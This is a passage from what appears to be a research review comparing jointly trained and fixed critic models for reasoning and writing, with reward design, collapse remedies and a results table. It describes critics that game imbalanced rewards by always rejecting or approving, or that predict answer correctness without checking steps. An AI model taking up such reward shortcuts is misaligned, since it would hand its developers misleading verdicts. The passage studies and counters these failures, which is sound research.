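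The check is weakest when it comes from another model. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 of the revisions that gpt-oss-120B had judged. The two judges picked the same best critique out of four for 89.5% of the drafts, so the reward is unlikely to reflect a quirk of one judge, though the two could still share a preference. A blind comparison by people gives more independent support. They preferred the writer trained with the new reward to the original model on 42 of 50 prompts.

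A critic can also drift towards giving the same verdict every time, and which verdict depends on how often the reasoner is right. If 80% of the reasoner's answers are wrong, a critic that always rejects earns an average reward of 0.8 for its final verdicts, while one that correctly judges 70% of right solutions and 70% of wrong ones earns only 0.7. Zha and colleagues encountered this early in training, when most answers were wrong and the critic soon rejected everything. As a reasoner improves, approving everything comes to earn more than rejecting everything.

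Their remedy is to weight each kind of solution, right or wrong, in inverse proportion to the square root of its frequency. With 90 wrong solutions and 10 right ones, the wrong ones have three times as much total influence as the right ones instead of nine times. The software updates the weights throughout training to account for the reasoner's progress. With this change, the critic's F1 score on final verdicts rose steadily, which is evidence that the critic avoided the collapse.

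The other teams mostly relied on balanced data. Tang and colleagues kept at most one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, and Chen and colleagues mixed correct steps with planted errors. Balanced data did not guarantee a balanced critic, as the swings in *SPC*'s acceptance rate show. Xu and colleagues checked for drift by counting verdicts. After fine-tuning alone, their model called only 4% of its final answers wrong, although 27% were. With the critique reward, it called 21% wrong, and the true share was 29%. Similar totals rule out a critic that always approves, but a critic could reach a similar total while flagging correct answers and missing incorrect ones.

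A critic may still learn to predict whether the answer is right without judging the steps. Any reward for verdicts on whole solutions permits this, since the critic can solve the problem itself and compare answers. Yet *RefCritic* and *RL Tango* used such rewards and produced critics that located errors better than comparable prompted models, so prediction had not entirely replaced step checking. *SPC* makes the shortcut harder because its critic never sees the final answer. Xie and colleagues remove one source of confusion from the labels by discounting solutions in which the model later repaired the step. When a sound step is instead followed by failure, they rely on the critic's own revisions.

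Averages over a whole benchmark can hide that a critic is predicting whether the final answer is right instead of judging the steps. A more direct test would measure error detection only on solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. A critic that predicts answer correctness would accept all of these solutions instead of flagging the wrong step.

### Joint training and a well-trained fixed critic

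The fairest available comparison is the one by Kim and colleagues, because their fixed critic had been trained and both versions used the same amount of data. The fixed critic trained on 6,000 requests, and the writer then trained on 6,000 pairs of drafts and revisions. In joint training, the two took turns over three rounds, each with a third of the data. All the writers in this table are Qwen3-8B:

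| Critic | Writing score | Key points covered in research reports | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.3 | 71.9% | 81.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, prompted | 75.4 | 73.5% | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained and then fixed | 76.0 | 75.2% | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained jointly | 76.7 | 76.1% | 83.2 |

Joint training was better on every measure, but it accounted for only about a sixth of the total gain in writing and a fifth of the gain in key points. The prompted critic, which had no training, achieved 70% of the total gain in writing. The difference between joint training and a fixed critic was clearer in human judgments than in the automatic scores. In a blind comparison on 50 writing prompts, people preferred the jointly trained writer 36 times and the writer with the fixed critic 5 times.

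Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating the critic. In joint training, the writer also produced new drafts and revisions after each round, while the other writer learned from pairs made entirely by the starting model. The newer training data could explain some of the gain. A three-round run that updated only the writer would separate the two effects.

The evidence is weaker for step critics in mathematics. Zha and colleagues compared joint training against a fixed critic only on the letter-joining task, where the fixed critic's inaccurate step verdicts made the reasoner perform worse than one trained with ordinary GRPO. The Generative Adversarial Reasoner did better than a version with a fixed, tuned critic, but joint training also gave its critic extra training. Xu and colleagues did not train a reasoner against a separate fixed critic.

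Joint training has not produced the most accurate step critics either. The jointly trained critic from *RL Tango* averaged 43.9 on *ProcessBench*, while the one that Xie and colleagues trained separately averaged 57.4. Both have 7 billion parameters, and neither learned from human step labels. But the separately trained critic started from a model specialised in mathematics and learned from a million automatically labelled steps, so separate training alone can't explain the difference.

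Comparisons of training compute also depend on what is counted. Zha and colleagues report that their reasoner needed only 60 updates to match 200 updates of ordinary GRPO. But the critic was updated once for every three reasoner updates, which adds about 20 updates, and preparing it beforehand took another 40. The critic also had to write a critique of every solution.

A fixed critic has the advantage that several reasoners can share it. In another test by Kim and colleagues, Qwen3-8B gained 3.6 points from a critic trained for it and 2.3 points from one trained for a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. Tang and colleagues also tried the stronger of their two critics on a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B. Filtering its solutions with the critic before a majority vote over 32 samples raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by 1.5 points. A jointly trained critic might also transfer, but it would have to be trained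 again to stay matched to each new reasoner.
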